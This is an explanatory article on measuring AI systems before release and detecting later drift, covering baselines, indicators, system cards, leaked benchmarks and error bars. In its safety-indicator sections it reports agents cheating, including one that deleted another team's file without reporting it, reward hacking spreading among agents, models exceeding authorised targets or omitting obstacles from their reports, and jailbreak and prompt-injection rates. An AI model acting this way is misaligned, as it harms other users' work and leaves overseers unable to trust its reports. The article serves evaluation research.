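# Measuring AI Systems Before Release: Baselines and the Detection of Later Drift

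## What a baseline is and why drift cannot be measured without one

Before an organisation releases an artificial intelligence (AI) system, it normally measures how often the system's answers are right, how often it breaks down and how often it produces something harmful. The results, together with a record of how the testers obtained them, form the system's baseline. Once people are using the system, the organisation can repeat the measurements and compare the new results with the baseline. If accuracy has fallen, the system may have got worse. But it's also possible that the tests were easier than real use, that somebody has since started marking answers more strictly, or that the difference is due to chance.

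The problem arises both for conventional predictive models, which turn a fixed list of inputs into a number or a category (such as a patient's risk of infection), and for language models, which take in and produce text. Both go through testing, release and then monitoring, which is measurement during real use. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares monitoring to the routine quality control of medical imaging equipment. The comparison is a good one because a hospital checks a scanner at intervals against reference readings, and without those readings the checks could not show whether the scanner had changed.

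### The terms

Suppose a phone company puts an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions. An *indicator* is a quantity used to measure accuracy, reliability or safety, such as the share of the assistant's answers that are correct. The *pre-release baseline* is the set of indicator values before release, together with the conditions of measurement. For this assistant, it might be 92% correct on the company's test questions, with a particular version of the model, particular instructions and a particular grader (the person or program that marks the answers). The *early-production baseline* is the set of values for the same indicators in the first stable period of real use, for example 88% correct on customers' own questions in the first two weeks.

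*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, defines "baseline" more loosely to include a model's training data, a reference dataset, a validated period, or any other standard of comparison. It also notes that the same metric can lead to different conclusions under different baselines. Two teams may both report "no deviation from baseline" when one has compared this week's questions with the training data and the other has compared this week's error rate with last month's.

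*Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or performance relative to a baseline. It comes in three kinds.

- *Data drift* is a change in the inputs. More of the phone company's customers start asking about charges abroad.
- *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, so "30 days" becomes the wrong answer to a question that customers ask in the same words as before.
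- *Behavioural drift* is a change in how the system responds to the same inputs. In March the assistant explains how to cancel a contract, and in June it refuses, because the supplier has altered the underlying model.

*Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) expresses the first two in symbols. P(x) is how often each input x occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer for x. In "real concept drift" only P(y|x) changes, and in "virtual drift", which corresponds to data drift here, only P(x) changes. Both are changes in the world around the system, so an assistant can lose accuracy through either even if nobody has changed it.

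Usage varies on this too. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) also applies "concept drift" to changes in the inputs, but only if they are unforeseeable. Hotter weather every summer does not count because it is part of the normal pattern. If the phone company takes its early-production baseline in two weeks of February, it will contain no holiday season, and the ordinary July rush of questions about charges abroad will look like drift. Naveed and colleagues found 19 challenges in the literature, including the difficulty of telling real drift from seasonal variation and noise.

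An AI agent works through a task in many steps and may take a different route each time, so measuring its behavioural drift requires a slightly different kind of baseline. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends running the same scenario repeatedly to establish how much the runs differ when nothing has changed. Only behaviour outside that range counts as drift.

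A *regression* is a loss of performance caused by a specific change to the system. The term comes from software testing, where the International Software Testing Qualifications Board glossary (ISTQB, 2018) defines it as a degradation in quality "due to a change". If the phone company shortens the assistant's instructions to save money and the answers about refunds get worse, that is a regression. A regression can also be behavioural drift, depending on what the observer knows. In the cancellation example, the supplier knows what it changed in the model and when, while the phone company sees only that the same question now gets a different reply.

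Many writers do not make these distinctions. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for public comment, treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for the same thing. That may be harmless when a regulator is asking an open question, but it causes problems for someone who has to repair a system, because the repairs differ. Concept drift calls for new information or new training, while a regression may need only a return to an earlier version.

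### Four parts of one difference

All of this comes together in a piece of bookkeeping. Let *B* be the recorded pre-release baseline and *M* the value somebody records later, in real use. Then

*M* − *B* = lab-to-field gap + real change over time + instrument change + sampling noise

The *lab-to-field gap* is the difference between test results and results in real use that is already present on the first day, so it is not drift. *Real change over time* is any later change in how the system performs, whether from drift or a regression. *Instrument change* is a change in the test, the grader or the settings that alters the measured value even though the system is the same. *Sampling noise* is the chance variation in measured values that comes from using a limited number of cases.

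The equation is true by definition. Let *L* be the system's true accuracy on the kind of question in the test, *F*₀ its true accuracy in real use just after release, and *F*ₜ its true accuracy in real use at the later date, all under the original grader. The gap is *F*₀ − *L* and the change over time is *F*ₜ − *F*₀. Their sum is *F*ₜ − *L*, the whole true difference. The recorded values differ from the true ones only through the instrument and chance. The equation therefore makes no predictions, but anyone using it to explain a fall in accuracy has to ask which term the fall belongs to.

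Engineers at Google have long used a split of this kind. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* divides the difference between training and live performance into three steps: from the training data to data held back from training, from the held-back data to the next day's data, and from the next day's data to live use. Each step points to a different cause. A large drop at the second step suggests that some of the model's inputs go out of date quickly. A discrepancy at the third step probably indicates an engineering error, since the same model should give exactly the same result for the same example wherever it runs. Google's version has no separate term for a change of instrument.

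The way a test is given and scored can change the result considerably. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five language models the same test items in two formats, once as multiple-choice questions and once without the answer options. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, and another language model judged the free-text answers. Without the options, measured safety rose by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts), while the score on a general-knowledge test fell by 9.2 points. One model went from 90% to 99% on the bias questions. Gringras attributes these gaps to the combination of format and grader, not to differences in how safe the models are.

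The opposite signs rule out a standard correction. Many developers also switch formats without thinking of it as a switch, because their pre-release test is multiple-choice, while real users type questions and get prose back. A developer who compares the two gets a single number that combines the effect of the format change with the difference between lab and field.

### A five-point fall

The phone company's assistant was 92% correct before release, 88% correct in its first two weeks of use and 87% correct six months later. These are invented figures; assume that the same grader marked all the answers. Someone who sees only the first and last values will conclude that the assistant has lost five points in six months. With the middle value the calculation is different:

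- lab-to-field gap: 88 − 92 = −4 points
- change over time: 87 − 88 = −1 point

Four-fifths of the fall was there from the start. The remaining point may be drift, but with a few hundred answers per sample, a difference that small could easily be chance.

These numbers could arise even if the assistant itself never changed. Suppose it always gets 95% of questions about ordinary bills right and 75% of questions about charges abroad. Charges abroad made up 15% of the questions in the company's test set, which gives 0.85 × 95 + 0.15 × 75 = 92. Real customers asked about them 35% of the time from the first day, which gives 88, and 40% of the time six months later, which gives 87. A different mix of questions caused both drops, but the four points come from an unrepresentative test and the one point from data drift. The two drops differ only in timing, which the company could not know if it had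 not measured accuracy in the first two weeks.

Without that measurement, there is one equation with several unknowns. Each of the following histories produces a recorded fall from 92% to 87% (figures are in percentage points and exclude sampling noise).

| What happened | Lab-to-field gap | Change over time | Instrument change | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test was easier than real use, and the mix of questions then shifted a little | −4 | −1 | 0 | A more realistic test and better answers on charges abroad |
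| The test was realistic, but the assistant's information went out of date | 0 | −5 | 0 | New information for the assistant |
| The assistant and the questions stayed the same, but a new grader is stricter | 0 | 0 | −5 | Marking the old answers again with the new grader |
| A lenient new grader hides part of a real decline | −4 | −3 | +2 | Marking the old answers again, then finding the cause of the decline |

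A company that believes its system has got worse, when in fact the test questions have changed, might go back to the version it released six months ago. That would not raise the score, because the old version would also score 87% on today's questions.

If the company loses the pre-release value instead, it knows only that accuracy went from 88% to 87%. It would correctly call the assistant stable, but it would not learn that the test overstated accuracy by four points, and it would use the same test on the next version.

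A wrong baseline value can do more damage than a missing one, because people trust it. If some of the test questions leaked into the model's training data and raised its score from 89% to 92%, every later comparison with that score is off by three points. Collecting more live data makes the later value more precise but does not correct the baseline. An incomplete record causes similar trouble. The direct way to measure a change in the grader is to run the old and new versions on the same material, which is impossible if nobody kept the original answers and the grader's instructions.

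The early-production baseline also has weaknesses. Any drift during the first two weeks becomes part of the baseline and is counted as gap. The first users may also be keener or more forgiving than later ones, which is why the definition asks for a *stable* period. And somebody has to find out which of the customers' answers were correct. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) frames monitoring as a statistical comparison of two samples, one from before release and one from after, and warns that correct answers for the second sample are often late, costly or unavailable. This probably explains why changes in the inputs were among the properties monitored most often in Naveed and colleagues' review, while only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift. A company can observe changes in the inputs without knowing any correct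 answers.

### The state of practice according to NIST

The broadest account of how organisations handle this is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops, held in April and May 2025, and a literature review. One workshop had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the third, a meeting of NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87 as the team followed citations and took suggestions from attendees.

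Rao and colleagues define post-deployment monitoring broadly. "Post-deployment" begins once a system is in at least partial working operation, so a limited trial with real users counts. "Monitoring" means any measurement, continuous or not, of the system and the components that interact with it directly. It excludes effects on the economy or on society at large. Within this scope, they distinguish six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Baselines come under functionality, which concerns whether the system continues to work as intended.

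The paper lists "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a gap, meaning an area that is under-explored or gets too little attention. Attendees asked what assumptions monitoring starts from, and one of their questions was "Were performance baselines established?" They also wanted "deviation thresholds", which set how far a system can move from the baseline before a review or correction is required.

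This is thin evidence of how many organisations lack a usable first value. The entry rests on a handful of anonymous remarks, which the hosts wrote down in notes without recording the sessions, and the authors did not survey what companies do. It does show that people who work on monitoring regard the matter as unsettled. Naveed and colleagues' counts also support this. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation of it, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

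In NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues name detecting performance degradation and drift as a barrier, along with the shortage of reliable correct answers to check live output against. They also list as an open question which metrics and methods can carry over from testing to real use and which have to change. Every metric that has to change at release adds an instrument change to the lab-to-field gap, and the developer can separate that change from the rest of the gap only by applying the old and new metrics to the same answers.

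## Which indicators are measured before release and what must be recorded with them

The phone company's 92% is the share of test questions its assistant answered correctly. It doesn't measure whether a customer who asks the same question twice gets the same answer, how often the assistant refuses a reasonable request, or how often it invents a fee. Developers therefore measure several indicators, roughly grouped into accuracy, reliability and safety. The formulas are simple, but in some of them, choices such as what to divide by or how many attempts to allow change the value a lot.

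### Accuracy

Suppose a hospital tests a conventional model that predicts which patients will get an infection. Of 1,000 patients, 100 later get one. The model flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900.

- *Error rate* = wrong predictions / all predictions = (20 + 90) / 1,000 = 11%
- *Sensitivity* = infected patients flagged / all infected patients = 80 / 100 = 80%
- *Specificity* = healthy patients not flagged / all healthy patients = 810 / 900 = 90%

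The error rate is easy to misread. A model that never flagged anybody would be wrong only about the 100 infected patients, so its error rate would be lower (10%) even though its sensitivity was zero. The error rate also depends on who the patients are. If infections became twice as common and the model kept its sensitivity and specificity, it would miss 40 of 200 infected patients and wrongly flag 80 of 800 healthy ones, an error rate of 12%. Someone who watched only the error rate would think the model had got worse.

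Sensitivity and specificity depend in turn on the cut-off at which the hospital turns a risk score into a flag. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does without a cut-off and measures how well the model ranks cases:

AUC = pairs in which the infected patient has the higher score / all pairs of one infected and one healthy patient

The AUC is the share of pairs of one infected and one healthy patient in which the infected patient has the higher score, with ties counted as half. If three infected patients have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two healthy patients have scores of 0.4 and 0.2, the infected patient scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

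Because the AUC uses only the order of the scores, it would not change if a software fault halved every one of them. A doctor who reads "20%" for a patient whose real risk is 40% would care a lot. *Calibration error* picks this up. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by score and compares the average predicted risk in each bin with the share of patients who actually got an infection:

Calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |observedᵦ − predictedᵦ|

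Here *n*ᵦ is the number of patients in a bin and *N* is the total. Suppose 800 patients have an average predicted risk of 3% and 2% of them get an infection, while 200 have an average predicted risk of 38% and 42% of them get one. The calibration error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 percentage points. Over all 1,000 patients, the average predicted risk and the observed infection rate are both 10%, so comparing only these two figures would not reveal the error.

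These measures can also be applied to language models if the models state their confidence. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to rate their confidence after each task. They computed the calibration error and an AUC for whether successes had higher confidence than failures. They also used the *Brier score*, the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The Brier score gets worse if confidence is poorly calibrated or if it fails to rank successes above failures. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but the ranking had improved on only one of the two tests.

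### Reliability

Very different systems can have the same average accuracy. Suppose a tester gives two assistants the same five tasks, five times each, and both succeed in 20 of the 25 runs. Assistant A solves four of the tasks every time and never solves the fifth, while Assistant B solves every task four times out of five. A phone company could use A by sending the kind of question it gets wrong to a person, but with B the company wouldn't know which customers were about to get a wrong answer.

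Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with *outcome consistency*, the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and one that succeeds half the time contributes 0. Assistant A therefore scores 1, and assistant B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

Rabanser and colleagues applied this and eleven other metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each agent five times on every task in two tests, GAIA, which has 165 tasks of web research and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger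 model has more ways of approaching a task. The runs differed even with the *temperature* (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words) at zero, because rounding and server load also affect the output.

They also measured robustness, which is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An assistant whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% when customers write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" has a prompt robustness of 0.9. Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed. They differed much more in how well they handled reworded requests, which are certain to occur in any public chat window.

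A further choice is how many attempts to count. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, then

- success in at least one of *k* attempts (pass@*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ
- success in all *k* attempts (pass^*k*) = *p*ᵏ

If a model has a *p* = 0.9 chance of success on each of *k* = 8 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 99.999999%, and its chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The at-least-one measure suits a programmer who can try eight versions of some code and keep the one that works. A phone company needs the all-of-*k* measure, because eight customers with the same question about a refund each get only one answer.

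The 43% assumes that every task is equally hard. If the 90% came from an assistant like A, which always solves the same nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, the share of tasks with eight successes out of eight would be 90%. In general, the share lies between those two values, and finding the exact share requires repeated runs. Mixing up the two measures can easily create a false decline. An agent that succeeds in 60% of single attempts scores 99% when one success in five attempts is enough, and a company that recorded the 99% would see a 39-point drop on the first day of real use.

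### Safety

The basic safety indicator is the *disallowed output rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a response the developer's rules forbid. An assistant that refused everything would score perfectly on it, so developers also measure the *wrongful refusal rate*, the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors on both.

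The rate of fabricated answers depends on the denominator. Suppose an assistant answers 70 of 100 factual questions correctly, makes up answers to 12 and says it doesn't know the answers to the other 18. Its fabrication rate is 12% of all questions, 15% of the questions it tried to answer (12 of 82), or 40% of the questions it could not answer correctly (12 of 30). All three definitions are reasonable, but if a company switches from one to another between March and June, the rates for those months can't be compared directly.

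The number of attempts matters here too, since an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI reports that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. If an attacker made 100 independent attempts, the chance that all of them failed would rise from about 2% (0.9623¹⁰⁰) to about 81% (0.9979¹⁰⁰). Real attackers learn from each attempt, so assuming independence favors the model. In its tests of longer conversations, OpenAI measures resistance to repeated attacks directly, counting the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attacks.

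Cheating has become an indicator as agents have taken on longer tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It defines the cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report. The cheating rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

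An average over scenarios can hide a high rate in one of them. An average cheating rate of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembles that scenario would want to know this, so it's worth storing the result for each scenario along with the mean.

Cheating rates also depend on what the agent has seen before the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents that shared a record of each other's work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 32% if the earlier record had also been empty. If a developer tests agents with a clean memory and then releases them into teams with a shared history, the cheating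 rate measured before release is likely to be too low.

### What developers publish

A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports how it tested a new model, and it is the closest thing to a public pre-release baseline. Most of the values in it are hard to interpret without the previous model's results on the same tests. OpenAI, for example, builds its main safety tests from difficult conversations in real use, and warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. It also runs these tests without the separate filters that protect the finished product.

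OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The previous model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures below come from the system card, OpenAI's launch post (*GPT-6 Astra*), and a separate OpenAI post on the model's safeguards.

| Indicator | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target when facing a hard or impossible task | 48% | 0% |
| Refused disallowed requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
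| Completed computer tasks in the OSWorld 2.0 test | 65.7% | 72.6% |

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that someone has designed to get round a model's refusals.

Running both models under the same grader removes most of the effect of changes in the test. OpenAI says that scores from its older cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and test data change, and that the values for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. So comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's value in its own card with its value in Astra's card can't show whether it drifted, because the difference would mix changes in the model with changes in the test.

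Choosing prompts that defeated older models can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts comes from attacker programs instructed to defeat past GPT models, and the company says it expects those models to score low. If two equally good models each fail on a different tenth of all prompts, a tester who collects only the prompts that defeated the old model will find that it scores 0% on them and the new one 100%. If OpenAI built its cybersecurity set in the same way, some of the rise from 59% to 91.5% reflects how it chose the prompts. The model may also have trained against the same attacker that produced the prompts. OpenAI partly guards against this by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it kept out of training.

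Each new release is then compared with the one before it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) measures GPT-6.2 Astra against GPT-6 Astra. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that card, the new model performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The commentary adds that the model had lost some resistance to jailbreaks, after which OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals. The baseline allowed OpenAI to detect this regression and act on it before release.

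However, a rolling comparison can miss a slow decline. If five releases in a row are each one point worse than the last, each can pass as about the same as its predecessor, even though the total loss is five points. Evaluators can catch this by keeping one older model, or its stored answers, as a fixed reference and grading it again each time. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic about level scores. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve and the challenge to grow, so he thinks an unchanged score means falling behind.

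### The record of test conditions

All these comparisons require knowing how the first value was measured. The table lists what the phone company would have to record with its 92%. The *reasoning setting* controls how much intermediate work a model does before it answers.

| What to record | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | The supplier's model of 3 March, with the content filter on | A change of filter looks like a change in the model |
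| Harness | The company's instructions, access to the price list, no memory between conversations | Adding a memory looks like an improvement in the model |
| Reasoning setting | Medium | A later test on "low" looks like a decline |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, one attempt per question | The company compares the best of five attempts with a single one |
| Test items | All 500 questions with their reference answers | A different mix of questions looks like drift |
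| Grader | Its version and instructions, and all 500 marked answers | Stricter marking looks like a decline |
| Date | 10 March | An answer that was right in March counts as an error in June |

The record should identify the variant tested and its safeguards, because a model's name alone doesn't specify them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model sold in two forms with different safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received several variants of one model before its release. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the outer filters rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, an updated variant refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Refusal rates for "GPT-6.2 Astra" therefore ranged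 from close to zero to 100%, depending on the variant.

Even careful developers can get the other entries wrong at first. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after publication, changing the reasoning setting listed for the model's best result on the Vending-Bench test from "max" to "high". Anyone who relied on the first version and repeated the test at "max" could have found a decline that had not happened. (Reasoning settings can also affect whether a test detects drift at all, as discussed later.) OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, 19 days after publication because it had configured the test wrongly.

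The harness can matter more than anything else in the table. ARC-AGI-3, a test by the organisation ARC Prize, requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to the provider, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The run with the adapted harness also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

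OpenAI's launch post reports the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to it, but both scores measure a model and a harness together. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. A firm that will use the model with its reasoning preserved should also measure its baseline with reasoning preserved.

The record has to include the harness used for the test. If it listed only "GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, 99.9%", someone who repeated the test on the standard harness would report a 37-point drop even though the model had not changed.

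### Saturated and leaked tests

Complete records do not fix a test whose score no longer changes with the system's ability. This can happen through *saturation*, when the best systems get nearly everything right. If 95 of 100 questions are so easy that an assistant would still answer them correctly after losing much of its skill, only the other five can show the loss. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests for this reason. Dropping a saturated test makes sense for measuring progress, but a saturated safety test may still be worth running to detect a decline, because a fall from 99.99% would be hard to explain away. OpenAI similarly tries jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on each new model.

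Leaked test answers raise a model's score and make it less sensitive to changes in skill. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 20% of a test and gets 75% of the rest right through skill. It scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 75 = 80%. If it later gets only 65% of the rest right, a drop of ten points, its score falls by only eight because the remembered answers stay correct.

SWE-bench Verified had both problems. It consists of 500 programming tasks from real bug reports in open-source projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes tests that it cannot see. Developers used it as a standard measure from August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the review found material faults in 59.4% of them, or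 about 82. Often the hidden tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. If those 82 tasks were impossible to pass, the maximum score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the required detail from the project's release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score's six-point rise over the previous half-year. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three reproduced original fixes or details of the problem text in some cases. Leaks can also occur during the test. NIST uses SWE-bench Verified as an example of "solution contamination", in which an agent obtains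 information that it would not have in the realistic setting. The entry for the harness should therefore include whether the agent had internet access.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were unsolvable, no model could score above about 70%, so models must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of the hidden tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. Some broken tasks therefore lowered the score while others raised it, and nobody could correct for this without checking each task.

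Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The phone company can do the same with its 500 questions, but then it has to check the reference answers itself because no outsider will. In τ-bench, for example, earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set with results on the 26 sound tasks and found that agents were more accurate and better calibrated on the sound ones. On the faulty tasks, agents that were confident and correct had been marked wrong, which made them look overconfident.

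## How precisely the first value is known

If the phone company wrote another 500 test questions, exactly as hard as the first 500, and gave them to the same assistant on the same afternoon, the score would probably not be 92% again, but perhaps 91% or 94%. Some of the new questions would happen to suit the assistant better, the assistant might answer the same question differently on another attempt, and the grader might mark borderline answers inconsistently. The 92% is therefore an estimate, and a later fall is little evidence that the assistant has changed unless it is larger than the differences that arise by chance.

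Ordinary statistics has methods for working out the size of those differences, but language model developers mostly published scores without using them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) showed how to apply these methods to language models, and much of the later work builds on it.

### The standard error

The *standard error* is roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. If *p* is the share of right answers and *n* the number of separate questions, then

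Standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 90% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. In about 95% of such tests, the true accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score, which here is between 86% and 94%. With 2,000 questions, the range narrows to between 88.7% and 91.3%. Ten times as many questions make the score only about three times as precise, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

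The later value has an error of its own. If the company uses a new set of questions each time, then

Standard error of a difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, with 200 questions each time. The standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so the fall is about 1.2 standard errors (*z* = 1.2). An assistant that had not changed would produce a gap at least this large in about 22% of comparisons. With 2,000 questions each time, the standard error is 1.03 points and *z* is 3.9, and an unchanged assistant would produce a gap at least this large only about once in 10,000 comparisons. Analysts usually treat a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, which gives a false alarm in 5% of the comparisons where nothing has changed.

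These formulas assume that chance errors follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this assumption works for tests with thousands of questions but usually makes the error bars much too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred. In the extreme case, an assistant that gets 20 out of 20 right has a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty about its accuracy. For the same result, the Wilson interval, an older method without this fault, runs from 84% to 100%.

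### The choice of questions and the system's own randomness

The standard error above treats the 200 questions as a random draw from all the questions that customers could ask. Whether this is appropriate depends on what the company wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) separates *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on the particular questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the company only wants to know whether the assistant still does as well on the same 200 questions, it can ignore the uncertainty that comes from which questions were drawn. To estimate accuracy on all the questions customers could ask, it has to include that uncertainty, and the interval gets wider.

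Readers can easily mistake an interval that reflects only repeated runs for one that also allows for the choice of tasks and harness. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reanalysed the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which agents work at a computer's command line. The published intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

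Repeated runs can differ a lot even on fixed tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents in twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature, running each combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified without changing any setting. The best and worst scores for each combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and this small difference then led to a different approach to the problem. A company that ran such an agent once before release and once afterwards could easily record a three-point drop even if the agent had not changed.

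Asking each question several times and averaging the marks reduces this kind of noise. With *K* answers per question, the variance (the square of the standard error) that comes from the system's own randomness is divided by *K*, while the variance that comes from the choice of questions stays the same. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from those the system always gets wrong to those it always gets right. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

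So it helps to know which kind of noise is larger. NIST compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models scored about 83% on average. On "Penguins in a Table", the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others, so a tester would gain more from adding questions. On "Formal Fallacies", they were less consistent on each question, so repeating questions would help more. NIST separates the two kinds of noise with a *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability at the same time. In NIST's tests of 22 models, this method often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

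Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a cheaper way to reduce noise, because it can also change the average score. Bjarnason and colleagues saw one model's average score fall from 31.4% to 20.4% when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0. Another model's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs at zero. If customers will use the assistant at a higher temperature, a baseline at zero describes a different system and is still noisy.

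### The grader

Messing measured how much the choice of grader matters on AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three language models graded 141 answers under several wordings of the grading instructions. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions alone accounted for less than 0.5%. In Messing's analyses of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the real ones were two to three times as large.

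Collecting more data does not solve this. Messing simulated using one grader and one set of instructions on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The 95% intervals did reasonably well at 100 comparisons, but at 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around that grader's average rather than the average across graders. On the safety test, using three graders with three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much as the original reduced it by only another 5%.

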